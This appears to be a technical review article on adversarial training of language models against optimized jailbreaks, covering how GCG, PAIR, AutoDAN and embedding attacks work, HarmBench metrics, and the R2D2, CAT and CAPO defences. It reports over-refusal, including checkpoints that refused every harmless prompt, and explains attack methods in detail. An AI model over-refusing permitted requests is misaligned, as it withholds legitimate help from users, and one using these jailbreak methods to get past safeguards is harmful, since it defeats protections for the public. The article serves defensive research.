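# Adversarial training of language models against optimized jailbreaks: R2D2 and continuous adversarial training

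## Optimized jailbreaks and the idea of training on attacks

A large language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before companies release a model as a chatbot, they train it to refuse harmful requests, such as those for malware or help with a weapon. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to answer anyway. People wrote the early jailbreaks by hand, through trial and error. An automated search produces optimized jailbreaks, so anyone with the code and a suitable graphics processor can make one.

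Adversarial training is one defence against optimized jailbreaks, in which the developer generates attacks against the model during training and teaches it to refuse them. Researchers first developed the method for image classifiers, and in 2024 two groups applied it to language models with some success. One group built R2D2, which trains on a stored pool of text attacks. The other built continuous adversarial training (the algorithms CAT and CAPO), which shifts the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model.

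### How GCG searches for a jailbreak

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang et al., 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the attack behind much of this work. The attacker leaves the harmful request unchanged and adds a suffix, which was 20 tokens long in the original experiments. The algorithm then changes the suffix one token at a time.

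A complete harmful answer would make a poor target for the search. Many different answers would serve the attacker, and nobody knows beforehand which of them the model is likeliest to give. Zou and colleagues therefore aimed only at the opening of the reply, a phrase in which the model agrees and restates the request. A model that has begun by agreeing usually carries on with the harmful content. The restatement matters because a suffix that merely changed the subject to something innocent could also draw out a "sure". If $x$ is the prompt with its suffix and $t$ is the target opening, the algorithm minimizes the loss

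$$L(x) = -\log p(t \mid x),$$

which amounts to making $t$ as probable as possible.

An attacker working on an image can follow the gradient of a loss downhill, altering each pixel slightly. Text allows no slight alterations, since one token either replaces another or does not. GCG uses the gradient only to draw up a shortlist, and each step runs as follows:

1. The algorithm computes the gradient at every position in the suffix. This gives a rough estimate of how the loss would change if any other token in the vocabulary stood there.
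2. It keeps the 256 most promising replacements at each position and draws 512 single-token swaps at random from them.
3. It runs the model on all 512 candidate prompts, measures the true loss of each and keeps the best.

GCG is slow because it runs the model many times. Zou and colleagues ran 500 steps, which comes to 256,000 runs of the model for one suffix. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) puts the time for a single attack on a model with seven billion parameters (a "7B" model) at 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) estimates that GCG takes five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks in computer vision, where a single gradient computation can be enough.

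The search works much better on some models than on others. When Zou and colleagues optimized a separate suffix for each of 100 harmful behaviours, they succeeded on 99% of them with Vicuna 7B, an open chat model, and on 56% with Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta had given much more safety training. They also tried suffixes optimized on open models against commercial ones. Counting a behaviour as a success if any of several suffixes worked, they succeeded on 86.6% of behaviours with GPT-3.5, 46.9% with GPT-4 and 2.1% with Claude 2. Reused suffixes are a weak test of a defence because they were not optimized against the defended model. An adaptive attack, which the attacker generates afresh against that model, is a stricter test.

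Researchers have kept working on GCG. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) lists half a dozen variants meant to make the algorithm faster or stronger, and applies GCG to a 20-billion-parameter model.

### Other attacks

GCG requires access to the model's internals, and its suffixes are gibberish. Jain and colleagues found that a simple filter for improbable text caught practically all of them. Several other attacks produce readable prompts, and they recur in nearly every test of a defence:

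- **PAIR** has a second language model rewrite the request repeatedly in the light of the target's replies.
- **TAP** does the same but explores a branching tree of rewrites.
- **AutoDAN** starts from handwritten jailbreaks and evolves them with a genetic algorithm, which recombines and mutates the more successful ones.
- **PAP** has a language model rephrase the request using strategies of persuasion.
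- **Human jailbreaks** are templates that people have circulated online, into which the attacker pastes the request.

Readable attacks can still succeed against models released after 2023. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested PAIR and PAP on ten models released between 2023 and 2025. PAIR succeeded 80% of the time against Qwen3-235B and 14% of the time against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while PAP succeeded 66% and 15% of the time. A defence that stops only GCG therefore leaves models vulnerable to readable attacks.

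### Attack success rate and HarmBench

The usual yardstick is the attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of attack attempts that a classifier judges to have produced the harmful behaviour. A lower rate means a more robust model. Mazeika and colleagues write it as

$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\,y\big).$$

Here $y$ is a harmful behaviour, $g$ is the attack method that generated the prompts $x_1,\dots,x_N$, and $f_T(x_i)$ is the target model's $T$-token reply. The classifier $c$ returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise.

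Before 2024, nearly every group computed the attack success rate in its own way. Mazeika and colleagues counted at least nine evaluation set-ups in earlier work. They also found that the number of tokens the model generates before its reply is judged, a neglected setting, could shift the rate by up to 30%. Their benchmark, HarmBench, fixes that number at 512 and gives every group the same behaviours, classifier and procedure.

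HarmBench has 510 behaviours. Of these, 200 are plain requests, 100 ask for copyrighted text, 100 come with a passage of context and 110 come with an image. The behaviours cover cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, misinformation, harassment and other harms. Developers may tune an attack or a defence on a validation set of 100 behaviours but not on the other 410, which form the test set.

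An attack succeeds only if the model unambiguously attempts the behaviour. Buggy malware counts, because the benchmark is meant to measure willingness, not skill, but a reply that only discusses the behaviour does not. For everything except copyright, the judge is a version of Llama 2 13B that Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned for the task. It agreed with human labels 93.2% of the time, against 88.4% for an earlier judge based on GPT-4 and about 70% for the older method of searching replies for stock refusal phrases. For copyright, a program checks whether the protected text appears in the reply. HarmBench also includes a separate validation classifier for checking an attack's progress without optimizing against the final judge.

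In the first large run, with 18 attacks and 33 models, no attack broke every model and no model withstood every attack.

ASRs are not always comparable, even when they come from a shared procedure. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison in which GCG scored 31% and a rival attack scored 89%. GCG was scored on one reply per request, while the rival needed only one success among 392 replies. If a single try works one time in a hundred, the probability of at least one success in 392 tries is $1-0.99^{392}$, or about 98%. HarmBench avoids much of this problem by having the model always choose its most probable next token, so each prompt yields one fixed reply.

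Errors by the judge are harder to remove. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two models with the same true success rate of 50%, scored by a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. If the judge makes more false alarms than misses on one model and the reverse on the other, the measured rates can be 60% and 46%. The HarmBench classifier is considerably more accurate, but it still disagrees with people about one time in fifteen, so a gap of two or three points between two well-defended models may not reflect a real difference.

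### From image classifiers to language models

The standard statement of adversarial training comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. It is a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the parameters of the classifier and $L$ its loss, which is high when the classifier is wrong. The attacker solves the inner problem by choosing, from a set $S$ of permitted changes, the change $\delta$ that raises the loss most. The trainer solves the outer problem by choosing the parameters that keep this worst-case loss low. In practice, the trainer alternates between the two problems, taking a few gradient steps to corrupt the images in a batch and then updating the classifier on the corrupted images with their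 correct labels. Mądry and colleagues obtained a classifier of handwritten digits that was right more than 89% of the time under their strongest attack, and a classifier of small colour photographs (the CIFAR10 set) that was right 46% of the time.

For images, the set $S$ in this formula contains only changes too small to alter what a person sees. Training against them makes the classifier smooth, meaning that nearby inputs get the same answer. Mazeika and colleagues argue that jailbreaking is a different problem, because an attacker can type anything and need not stay near an original prompt or preserve its meaning. The defence must then restrict what the model can output for any input, and smoothness around known prompts is not enough. This is much harder, since no finite training run can cover all possible text. Jain and colleagues suggested limiting the attacker by computing budget instead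 of by the size of the change.

The attacker's aim differs too. In the image formula any wrong label will do, whereas a jailbreaker wants a particular harmful reply $\hat y$ to a harmful prompt $x$. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, write the attack as

$$\delta^{*}=\arg\min_{\delta\in T(x)}\,-\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta),$$

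where $f_\theta$ gives the probability of a reply and $T(x)$ is the set of permitted changes to the prompt. If $T(x)$ consists of suffixes, $x+\delta$ simply means the prompt followed by the suffix, and this is the problem GCG tries to solve. The trainer then minimizes a sum of three terms:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,\hat y)}\Big[\underbrace{-\log f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta^{*})}_{\text{toward}}+\underbrace{\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta^{*})}_{\text{away}}\Big]+\mathbb{E}_{(u,v)}\Big[\underbrace{-\log f_\theta(v\mid u)}_{\text{utility}}\Big].$$

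The toward loss makes a safe reply $y$, typically a short refusal, more likely under attack. The away loss makes the harmful reply $\hat y$ less likely. The utility loss is the ordinary training loss on harmless requests $u$ with good answers $v$, with no attack applied. This is no longer strictly a min-max problem, because the attacker tries to elicit the harmful reply rather than maximize the trainer's loss.

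Without the utility loss, a model could fully satisfy the toward and away losses by refusing every request, which would make it useless. Those losses involve only harmful prompts, for which the right output is always a refusal. Refusing everything is also easier to learn than telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Xhonneux and colleagues report that R2D2's designers found the utility loss necessary for this reason.

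### An early negative result

Jain and colleagues had run into the same collapse in 2023. When they fine-tuned a model only on harmful prompts paired with refusals, it soon refused harmless prompts as well. They therefore mixed the harmful prompts into ordinary instruction data. Generating GCG attacks during training required too much compute, so they used a fixed collection of prompts that human testers had written for Anthropic, none of which were optimized against the model being trained.

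Jain and colleagues started from LLaMA 7B, a model without safety training, and made one training example in five a harmful prompt with a refusal. GCG attacks succeeded 96% of the time with or without the harmful prompts in the mix. When they further trained a model that could already follow instructions, the attacks still succeeded 95% of the time. They also tried adding a step that pushed the model away from the harmful replies in the collection, which is similar to the away loss but cruder. The model then answered most instructions by repeating "cannot" or "harm", and with a smaller share of harmful prompts it repeated a single token.

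Even without an attack, the retrained models complied with 89% to 94% of the harmful requests. They had barely learned to refuse, so GCG had little resistance to overcome. This weakens the experiment as evidence that a fixed set of prompts can't replace attacks made against the model itself, which is how later work cites it. The experiment does show that a low-compute version of adversarial training failed, and that the away term can badly damage a model.

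### Over-refusal

Attack success rate (ASR) does not show whether a model has learned to refuse too much, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score of zero. Xu and colleagues found that 20 of the 28 benchmarks, frameworks and surveys they reviewed judged attacks by ASR alone. They warn that a defence that returns safe but empty text can appear robust.

Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) call it exaggerated safety and built *XSTest* to test for it. XSTest has 250 safe prompts of ten types that superficially resemble unsafe ones. Some use a violent word in an innocent sense ("What's the best way to gut a fish?"), some are set in a video game, and others ask for the definition of a crime or about a historical atrocity. Another 200 prompts are unsafe counterparts, often differing by only a word or two, and they reveal whether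 a model passes the safe part by complying with everything. Human annotators labeled each reply as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal, which includes replies that refuse and then answer anyway.

With Meta's original system prompt, Llama 2 70B Chat fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partially refused another 21.6%. Without it, the figures fell to 14% and 15.6%. Mistral 7B Instruct refused almost none of the safe prompts, but it also complied with some of the most unsafe ones. Röttger and colleagues attribute the refusals to oversensitivity to particular words. The Llama 2 chat models were also the most resistant to GCG before R2D2, so some of the apparent robustness in an ASR table may be a general readiness to refuse. The safe XSTest prompts are designed to look dangerous, so these percentages probably overstate how often the models refuse everyday requests.

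## R2D2: training against a stored pool of GCG attacks

Jain and colleagues had found that GCG took too much compute to run during training. Mazeika and colleagues reduced the compute needed with Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), which keeps a pool of GCG attacks throughout training and improves a few of them slightly at each step, so the model can train on an attack without waiting for a full GCG run. They adapted the idea from earlier work on fast adversarial training, and chose GCG because it was the most effective attack they had against robust models such as Llama 2.

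### The training loop

Each entry in the pool pairs an attack prompt $x_i$ with a target string $t_i$, the opening of the harmful reply that GCG tries to elicit. GCG keeps rewriting the prompt while the target stays the same. A training step runs as follows:

1. The trainer draws 8 entries at random from the pool of 180.
2. GCG improves each of the 8 prompts for 5 steps against the current model, and the new versions replace the old ones in the pool.
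3. The trainer computes the away and toward losses on these 8 attacks, and the utility loss on ordinary conversations.
4. The trainer adds up the losses and updates the model's weights once.
5. After every 50 training steps, the trainer resets a random 20% of the pool (36 entries), and GCG starts over on them.

The run lasts 500 training steps. The resets keep the attacks varied. Without them, the model might learn to resist only the 180 suffixes in the pool and close variants of them.

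### The losses

For an attack $x_i$ with target $t_i$, the two adversarial losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{away}}=-\log\big(1-f_\theta(t_i\mid x_i)\big),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{toward}}=-\log f_\theta(t_{\text{refusal}}\mid x_i),$$

where $t_{\text{refusal}}$ is a fixed refusal, the same for every attack. The trainer adds the utility loss to these two, giving all three equal weight, and minimizes the sum.

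R2D2's away loss cannot fall below zero, unlike the plain $\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta^{*})$ in the general formula for adversarial training, which the trainer can keep reducing long after the model has stopped giving the harmful reply. If $p$ is the probability of the target, the slope of R2D2's loss with respect to $\log p$ is $p/(1-p)$. This is 9 when $p$ is 0.9 and about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.01, so attacks that work affect training strongly and attacks that fail barely affect it. This may have helped R2D2 avoid the collapse that Jain and colleagues saw with their away term, but Mazeika and colleagues did not compare the two versions.

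Lan, Li and colleagues (2026) re-ran R2D2 in *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*. Their code applies the away loss to each token of the target separately, and ignores any token whose probability is already below about 0.7%. The loss can be much larger this way than when it is applied to the whole string. If a target has 20 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 90%, the whole string has a probability of only 12%, so the away loss is 0.13 on the whole string but averages 2.3 over the single tokens.

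### What the pool saves

Mazeika and colleagues started from the base version of Mistral 7B, which was trained to predict text but not to act as a chatbot. The ordinary conversations came from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues generated by GPT-3.5 Turbo. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, had filtered it from 1.47 million dialogues to about 200,000 for their own chat model, and R2D2 builds on their code. Training took 16 hours on eight A100s.

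Generating 180 attacks from scratch at 20 minutes each would take 60 A100-hours. That is less than the R2D2 run, but it would produce only one set of attacks against the untrained model, which would go out of date as the weights changed. Generating 8 new attacks at every training step would require 4,000 attacks and about 1,300 A100-hours, ten times as much as the entire R2D2 run. Even this estimate may be too low, since *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that a standard GCG run takes about two hours per prompt on its hardware.

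R2D2 makes 4,000 updates to its attacks, each consisting of 5 GCG steps, whereas a standard attack takes 500. These updates are spread over 180 pool entries, so each entry gets about 22 updates, or 111 GCG steps, over the whole run. Because of the resets, most attacks have had fewer steps than that. On average, only about 24 of the 180 entries would escape all nine resets before the final step. The model therefore trains mostly on attacks that are optimized far less than a determined attacker could manage. The method relies on the model changing slowly, so that an attack developed against an earlier version needs only small corrections.

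R2D2 still takes far more computation than ordinary fine-tuning. Lan and colleagues used 187 GPU-hours for their R2D2 run and 2.2 for an ordinary fine-tuning run with the same number of steps. The R2D2 run used faster processors, so the true ratio of computation is probably higher than 85 to 1. Continuous adversarial training avoids the search over text and needs much less computation.

### Results on HarmBench

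Mazeika and colleagues compared R2D2 mainly with Zephyr 7B, the chat model that Tunstall and colleagues built from the same base model. The table shows attack success rates in percent on all 400 text behaviours. It also includes Llama 2 7B Chat as an example of a model with extensive conventional safety training. In the stochastic few-shot attack, a second language model writes new prompts by imitating earlier ones that nearly succeeded.

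| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 69.5 | 5.5 | 32.5 |
| AutoDAN | 75.0 | 17.0 | 0.5 |
| Human jailbreaks | 66.0 | 13.6 | 0.8 |
| Stochastic few-shot | 62.0 | 43.5 | 4.3 |
| PAIR | 58.8 | 48.0 | 9.3 |
| TAP | 66.5 | 60.8 | 9.3 |
| PAP | 32.9 | 24.3 | 2.7 |
| Plain request, no attack | 65.8 | 14.2 | 0.8 |

The next best model against GCG, Llama 2 13B Chat, had an attack success rate of 30.0%, far higher than R2D2's. R2D2 also did much better than Zephyr against AutoDAN and human jailbreaks, which it had not seen in training, but only a little better against the readable prompts of PAIR and TAP.

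Mazeika and colleagues report that R2D2 had the third-lowest average attack success rate of all the models, at 19.1%, behind two Llama 2 models. Seven of the 16 attacks in that average are GCG or other token-by-token searches for a suffix. R2D2's average is 2.7% on those seven and 31% on the other nine, while Zephyr's is about 62% on both groups. R2D2 would have ranked lower on a benchmark with fewer suffix attacks.

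R2D2 is also weak on the 100 behaviours that come with a passage of context. When Mazeika and colleagues made these requests without any attack, R2D2 complied with 48% of them, compared with 1% of the 200 requests without context. Adding a GCG suffix to the requests with context lowered the rate to 21%, and suffixes optimized on other models lowered it to zero. For Zephyr, a GCG suffix raised the rate slightly, from 86% to 90%. R2D2 seems to have learned, at least in part, to refuse requests with a gibberish suffix, so GCG's low success rate against it overstates how well it recognizes harmful requests.

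Mazeika and colleagues drew a similar lesson from the results for PAIR, TAP and the few-shot attack. They noted that R2D2 helped least against attacks unlike the one used in training, and suggested that general robustness may require training on several kinds of attack.

Zephyr is also easy to improve on, because Tunstall and colleagues trained it to be helpful without addressing safety. It complied with 83% of the plain requests without context, and any training on refusals would probably have lowered that figure. Mazeika and colleagues did not include a better control, which would have been the same base model trained on the same harmful requests and refusals but without GCG. We therefore can't tell from their results how much of the improvement on plain requests, human jailbreaks or AutoDAN comes from training on optimized attacks.

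### The effect on ordinary answers

To check that R2D2 remained useful, Mazeika and colleagues ran MT-Bench, a set of questions in eight areas such as writing, reasoning and coding. The model answers each question and a follow-up, and GPT-4 grades both answers from 1 to 10. R2D2 scored 6.0 and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 scored 6.5. The researchers concluded that adversarial training can greatly improve robustness while preserving general performance.

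Mistral Instruct shares R2D2's base model but differs in training data and methods, so the half-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of R2D2. The scores may not be very stable either. Tunstall and colleagues list the older Mistral Instruct v0.1 at 6.84, higher than the score Mazeika and colleagues give its successor.

Zephyr scored 7.34, so using it as the baseline would make R2D2's drop in score look much larger. That comparison isn't fair either, as Mazeika and colleagues point out, because Zephyr went through a second stage of training on ranked pairs of answers, which R2D2 skipped. The right baseline is Mistral 7B trained on UltraChat with the same code but no adversarial losses, and they give no score for such a model.

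MT-Bench could also miss over-refusal, because a model could answer all the benchmark's questions well and still refuse to explain how to kill a process on a computer. Mazeika and colleagues did not test R2D2 on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

### A re-run with checkpoints

Lan and colleagues filled part of this gap two years later. They trained Mistral 7B with R2D2 and, separately, with ordinary fine-tuning on UltraChat, which supplies the baseline missing from the original work. They saved copies of each model (checkpoints) during training and tested several. Both runs used LoRA, which saves computing resources by freezing the original weights and training small additional matrices. They ran each method once, with one random seed.

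They attacked the checkpoints in two ways. For the replayed attack, they generated GCG prompts once, from one checkpoint, and reused them on all the others. For the adaptive attack, they ran GCG separately against each checkpoint. The table gives their results for R2D2 in percent. "XSTest refusals" includes partial refusals of the safe XSTest prompts.

| | Step 50 | Step 250 | Step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
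| Replayed GCG, success | 0 | 3.5 | 25.0 |
| Adaptive GCG, success | 0 | 41.5 | 61.3 |
| Adaptive AutoDAN, success | 0 | 15.8 | 27.0 |
| XSTest refusals | 100 | 66.4 | 22.8 |
| Harmless prompts answered fully | 0 | 15.0 | 25.0 |
| Harmless prompts answered at least partly | 0 | 63.3 | 86.7 |

None of the tested checkpoints was both robust and useful. At step 50, no attack succeeded, but the model also refused every safe prompt. By step 500, it answered most safe prompts, but adaptive GCG succeeded more than half the time.

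The last two rows come from a separate audit, in which Lan and colleagues checked whether a model that no longer refused was giving helpful answers. They recorded its answers to 60 harmless prompts, which covered everyday advice, reasoning, writing, information extraction and coding, and included some XSTest questions. Three annotators, who did not know which checkpoint had produced each answer, scored it 2 if it was clearly helpful, 1 if partly helpful, and 0 if it was a refusal, nonsensical, wrong or off-topic. At step 50, the model refused all 60 prompts.

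R2D2 gave few full answers at step 500, but the ordinary fine-tuned model did no better, at 21.7%, so the low share reflects a weak chat model more than any damage from R2D2. R2D2's downside is clearer in its refusals. At step 500, it still refused 13.3% of the 60 prompts and 22.8% of the safe XSTest prompts, while the ordinary model refused none of the 60 and 7.6% of the XSTest prompts.

The utility loss is meant to prevent the blanket refusal seen at step 50. Although it was included from the start, it evidently took many more steps to restore ordinary answers, and the model started complying with attacks again at the same time.

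The replayed attacks made the later checkpoints look much more robust than they were. At step 250, replayed attacks succeeded 3.5% of the time, while fresh ones succeeded 41.5% of the time. Replayed attacks succeeded less often against R2D2 at step 500 (25%) than against the ordinary model (57.8%). Lan and colleagues ran no adaptive attacks on the ordinary model, so the size of R2D2's advantage against such attacks is unknown.

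### Where the model controls refusal

Researchers can partly trace refusal to a model's activations, the numbers each layer produces as the model reads a prompt. Subtracting the average activations for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones gives a direction closely tied to refusal. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, found that GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and human jailbreaks all shift a prompt's activations away from the harmful side along this direction. When they restored the usual value along it, the attacks largely stopped working.

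Lan and colleagues looked for the layer where such a direction best controlled refusal without greatly disturbing the model's response to safe prompts. In R2D2, this was layer 23 or 24 up to step 100, and the first layer (layer 0) at steps 250 and 500. In the ordinary model, the best layer had already moved to layer 0 by step 50, but that model was far less robust at that point than R2D2 was after the same change. The layer's location alone therefore does not explain robustness.

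At step 500, they removed the direction along with two related ones. This cut the success of replayed GCG from 25% to zero, but XSTest refusals rose from 22.8% to 96.8% and full answers to harmless prompts fell from 25% to 3.3%. The same small set of directions affected refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. This is some evidence that R2D2 had adjusted a general tendency to refuse rather than given the model a separate, more reliable way to recognize harm.

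### Two very different GCG results

The 61.3% that Lan and colleagues reported for adaptive GCG conflicts with the 5.5% that Mazeika and colleagues reported. Both groups trained Mistral 7B for 500 steps with the same pool size, number of GCG steps and resets, then ran fresh GCG attacks on 400 HarmBench behaviours. Lan and colleagues do not discuss the discrepancy.

LoRA is the most obvious possible explanation. Lan and colleagues applied it only to the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, so R2D2 could change only a small part of the model. Mazeika and colleagues do not state which weights they trained, but they used code from Tunstall and colleagues, who trained all of them. A model with fewer adjustable weights may be less able to learn robust refusal and ordinary conversation at once.

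Lan and colleagues also gave the away and toward losses half the weight of the utility loss, while the published R2D2 formula weights all three equally. A relatively stronger utility loss would push the model to answer more and refuse less. The two groups may also have used different batch sizes or run the final GCG attack with different settings, and with a single seed, some of the difference in results could be due to chance.

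The re-run shows that following R2D2's main settings is not enough to reproduce its robustness to GCG. It does not show that the original measurement was wrong, since the two groups tested different trained models. The original model's MT-Bench score of 6.0 is also too high for a model that refuses everything, as the early checkpoints did. Repeating the re-run with all the weights trained would test whether LoRA caused the difference in robustness.

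## Continuous adversarial training: CAT and CAPO

Most of R2D2's computation goes into searching for better adversarial text. Xhonneux and colleagues avoided that search by attacking the prompt's embeddings instead. A language model first converts each token of a prompt into an embedding, a vector of up to several thousand numbers. Unlike text, these numbers can change gradually, so an attack can follow the gradient directly, as attacks on images do.

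### The embedding attack

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) introduced the attack. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues shifted the embeddings of prompts to Llama 2 7B Chat, with no limit on the size of the shift, until the model began the harmful reply. This worked for every behaviour they tried and took 8.8 forward and backward passes on average. (A forward pass runs the model on a prompt, and a backward pass computes the gradient.) The shifted embeddings match no real words, so an attacker can't type them into a chatbot and needs the model's weights to use them. A developer has the weights, so the attack is practical for training.

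During training, Xhonneux and colleagues limit how far the attack can shift each of the prompt's embeddings. The attack replaces the embeddings $E(v_1),\dots,E(v_n)$ with $E(v_1)+\delta_1,\dots,E(v_n)+\delta_n$, where no $\delta_i$ may be longer than $\epsilon$. They set $\epsilon$ to 0.05 times the average length of the model's embeddings for Mistral 7B and Llama 2, and 0.075 times for Zephyr. For Gemma and Phi-3, the paper's text gives 0.1, but its table of CAT settings gives 0.3.

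The attack on a harmful prompt $x$ with harmful reply $\hat y$ runs as follows:

1. The trainer computes how the log-probability of $\hat y$ would change with each number in each embedding.
2. It moves every number by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in whichever direction makes $\hat y$ more likely:
$$\delta \leftarrow \delta+\alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta \log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)\big).$$
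3. It shortens any shift that has become longer than $\epsilon$.
4. It repeats these steps until it has taken ten, and the result is the attack $\delta^*$.

The sign function keeps the step size the same however large or small the gradient is. When Schwinn and colleagues left the function out, their attack needed about ten times as many steps.

### CAT and its cut-offs

CAT trains on these attacks with the same three kinds of loss as R2D2, but weights the toward and away losses half as much as the utility loss. The safe reply is always "Sorry, I can't do that", the harmful prompts come from HarmBench's training data, and the ordinary conversations come from UltraChat. Each batch of 64 examples has seven ordinary conversations for every harmful prompt. To save memory, Xhonneux and colleagues used LoRA on all the linear layers and stored the model's weights at 4-bit precision.

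CAT's away loss is the log-probability of the harmful reply, so it has no lower limit, whereas R2D2's levels off near zero once that reply is unlikely. At a probability of 1%, CAT's term is $-4.6$, and each halving lowers it by another 0.69. In preliminary runs, the away loss tended to dominate training, and the affected models stopped answering harmless requests.

Xhonneux and colleagues therefore added cut-offs. Once a loss $L'$ falls below a threshold $c$, they reduce its slope to a thousandth:

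$$L=\begin{cases}L' & \text{if } L'\ge c,\\ 0.999\,c+0.001\,L' & \text{if } L'<c.\end{cases}$$

The threshold is usually $-5$ for the away loss, a probability of about 0.7%, and 0.5 for the toward loss, a probability of about 61%. The paper's formula reverses the two cases, which would nearly switch off training while the model was still failing. This is presumably a mistake, since the appendix describes clamping low values.

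They also tried R2D2's away loss with embedding attacks and could not find a model that was both robust and useful. A bounded away loss is therefore not enough to prevent collapse, at least in this setting.

### CAPO and its target margin

CAPO needs no ordinary conversations. It adapts preference learning, in which the trainer gives the model two replies to the same prompt and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Here the preferred reply is the refusal $y$ and the other is the harmful reply $\hat y$. CAPO compares the model under attack with a frozen copy of the original model, $f_{\theta_0}$, which receives the prompt without the attack:

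$$h=\log\frac{f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta^*)}{f_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta^*)}{f_{\theta_0}(\hat y\mid x)},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{CAPO}}=\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2.$$

With $\beta=0.25$, the target for $h$ is $1/(2\times0.25)=2$. The loss is zero when the attacked model's odds of a refusal over the harmful reply are $e^2\approx7.4$ times the original model's odds without an attack.

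Suppose the original model gives the refusal a log-probability 4 higher than the harmful reply, and an attack makes it 4 lower. Then $h=-8$ and the loss is 100. Training reduces the loss until the refusal is 6 ahead. If its lead grew to 10, the loss would rise to 16. This stopping point serves the same purpose as CAT's cut-offs. A smaller $\beta$ sets a larger margin.

Xhonneux and colleagues argue that the loss prevents the model from refusing everything by keeping it close to the original model. But the loss is computed only on harmful prompts, so it can protect ordinary answers only indirectly.

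### How much computation the methods save

Xhonneux and colleagues measured computation by counting forward and backward passes through the model. R2D2 updates an attack with 5 GCG steps, each taking 513 forward passes and one backward pass, for a total of 2,570. The embedding attack takes 10 forward and 10 backward passes, so R2D2 uses 128.5 times as many.

For a whole training run, they count 165.6 million passes for R2D2, 552,960 for CAPO and 234,000 for CAT. The 299-fold difference they highlight is between R2D2 and CAPO. R2D2 needs about 708 times as many passes as CAT.

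The R2D2 total assumes 2,000 training steps with 32 attacks each, a batch size taken from the HarmBench code repository. The HarmBench paper gives 500 steps and 8 attacks per step. With 500 steps, the ratio for CAPO drops to about 75. With 8 attacks per step as well, it drops to about 19.

The saving appears larger when measured in running time. Xhonneux and colleagues measured 3.2 seconds per weight update on one A100, which comes to about 42 minutes for CAT's 780 steps and 19 minutes for CAPO's 360. Mazeika and colleagues reported 128 A100-hours for R2D2, roughly 185 times as long as CAT and 400 times as long as CAPO. LoRA may account for some of that difference, and the exact ratio is uncertain, but continuous adversarial training can train a 7B model against attacks in under an hour on one A100.

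### Attack results

The table shows attack success rates in percent on the first 40 behaviours of HarmBench's test set. Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini has 3.8 billion parameters, and Google's Gemma model has 2 billion. The in-context attack puts 64 examples of compliant replies before the request.

| Model | Training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | In-context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | None | 25 | 12.5 | 40 | 85 |
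| Phi-3 Mini | CAT | 5 | 2.5 | 40 | 0 |
| Phi-3 Mini | CAPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17.5 |
| Gemma 2B | None | 70 | 12.5 | 27.5 | 42 |
| Gemma 2B | CAT | 5 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemma 2B | CAPO | 17.5 | 5 | 12.5 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 87.5 | 65 | 90 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B | CAT | 17.5 | 0 | 77.5 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | CAPO | 20 | 0 | 7.5 | – |
| Zephyr 7B | None | 75 | 60 | 87.5 | 97.5 |
| Zephyr 7B | CAT | 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
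| Mistral 7B base | R2D2 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 42.5 |

Both methods greatly reduced the success of GCG, although neither used text attacks in training. CAT was less effective against PAIR, which still succeeded 77.5% of the time on Mistral and worked as well on Phi-3 as it had before training. CAPO did far better against PAIR on both models. However, it used about 23,000 attacks in training, compared with 6,200 for CAT, so the loss function may not be the only reason. On Mistral, part of the improvement may come from a general tendency to refuse, since the CAPO model refused about a third of a set of simple harmless requests.

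The paper is inconsistent about two of these results. Its table labels the trained Zephyr model CAPO, but the model's benchmark scores match those for CAT in a bar chart. The text also attributes the 10% attack success rate under PAIR to CAT, while the chart appears to show no successes against that model under GCG, AutoDAN or PAIR. For R2D2 under PAIR, the text gives 40%, while the table and the chart give 60%.

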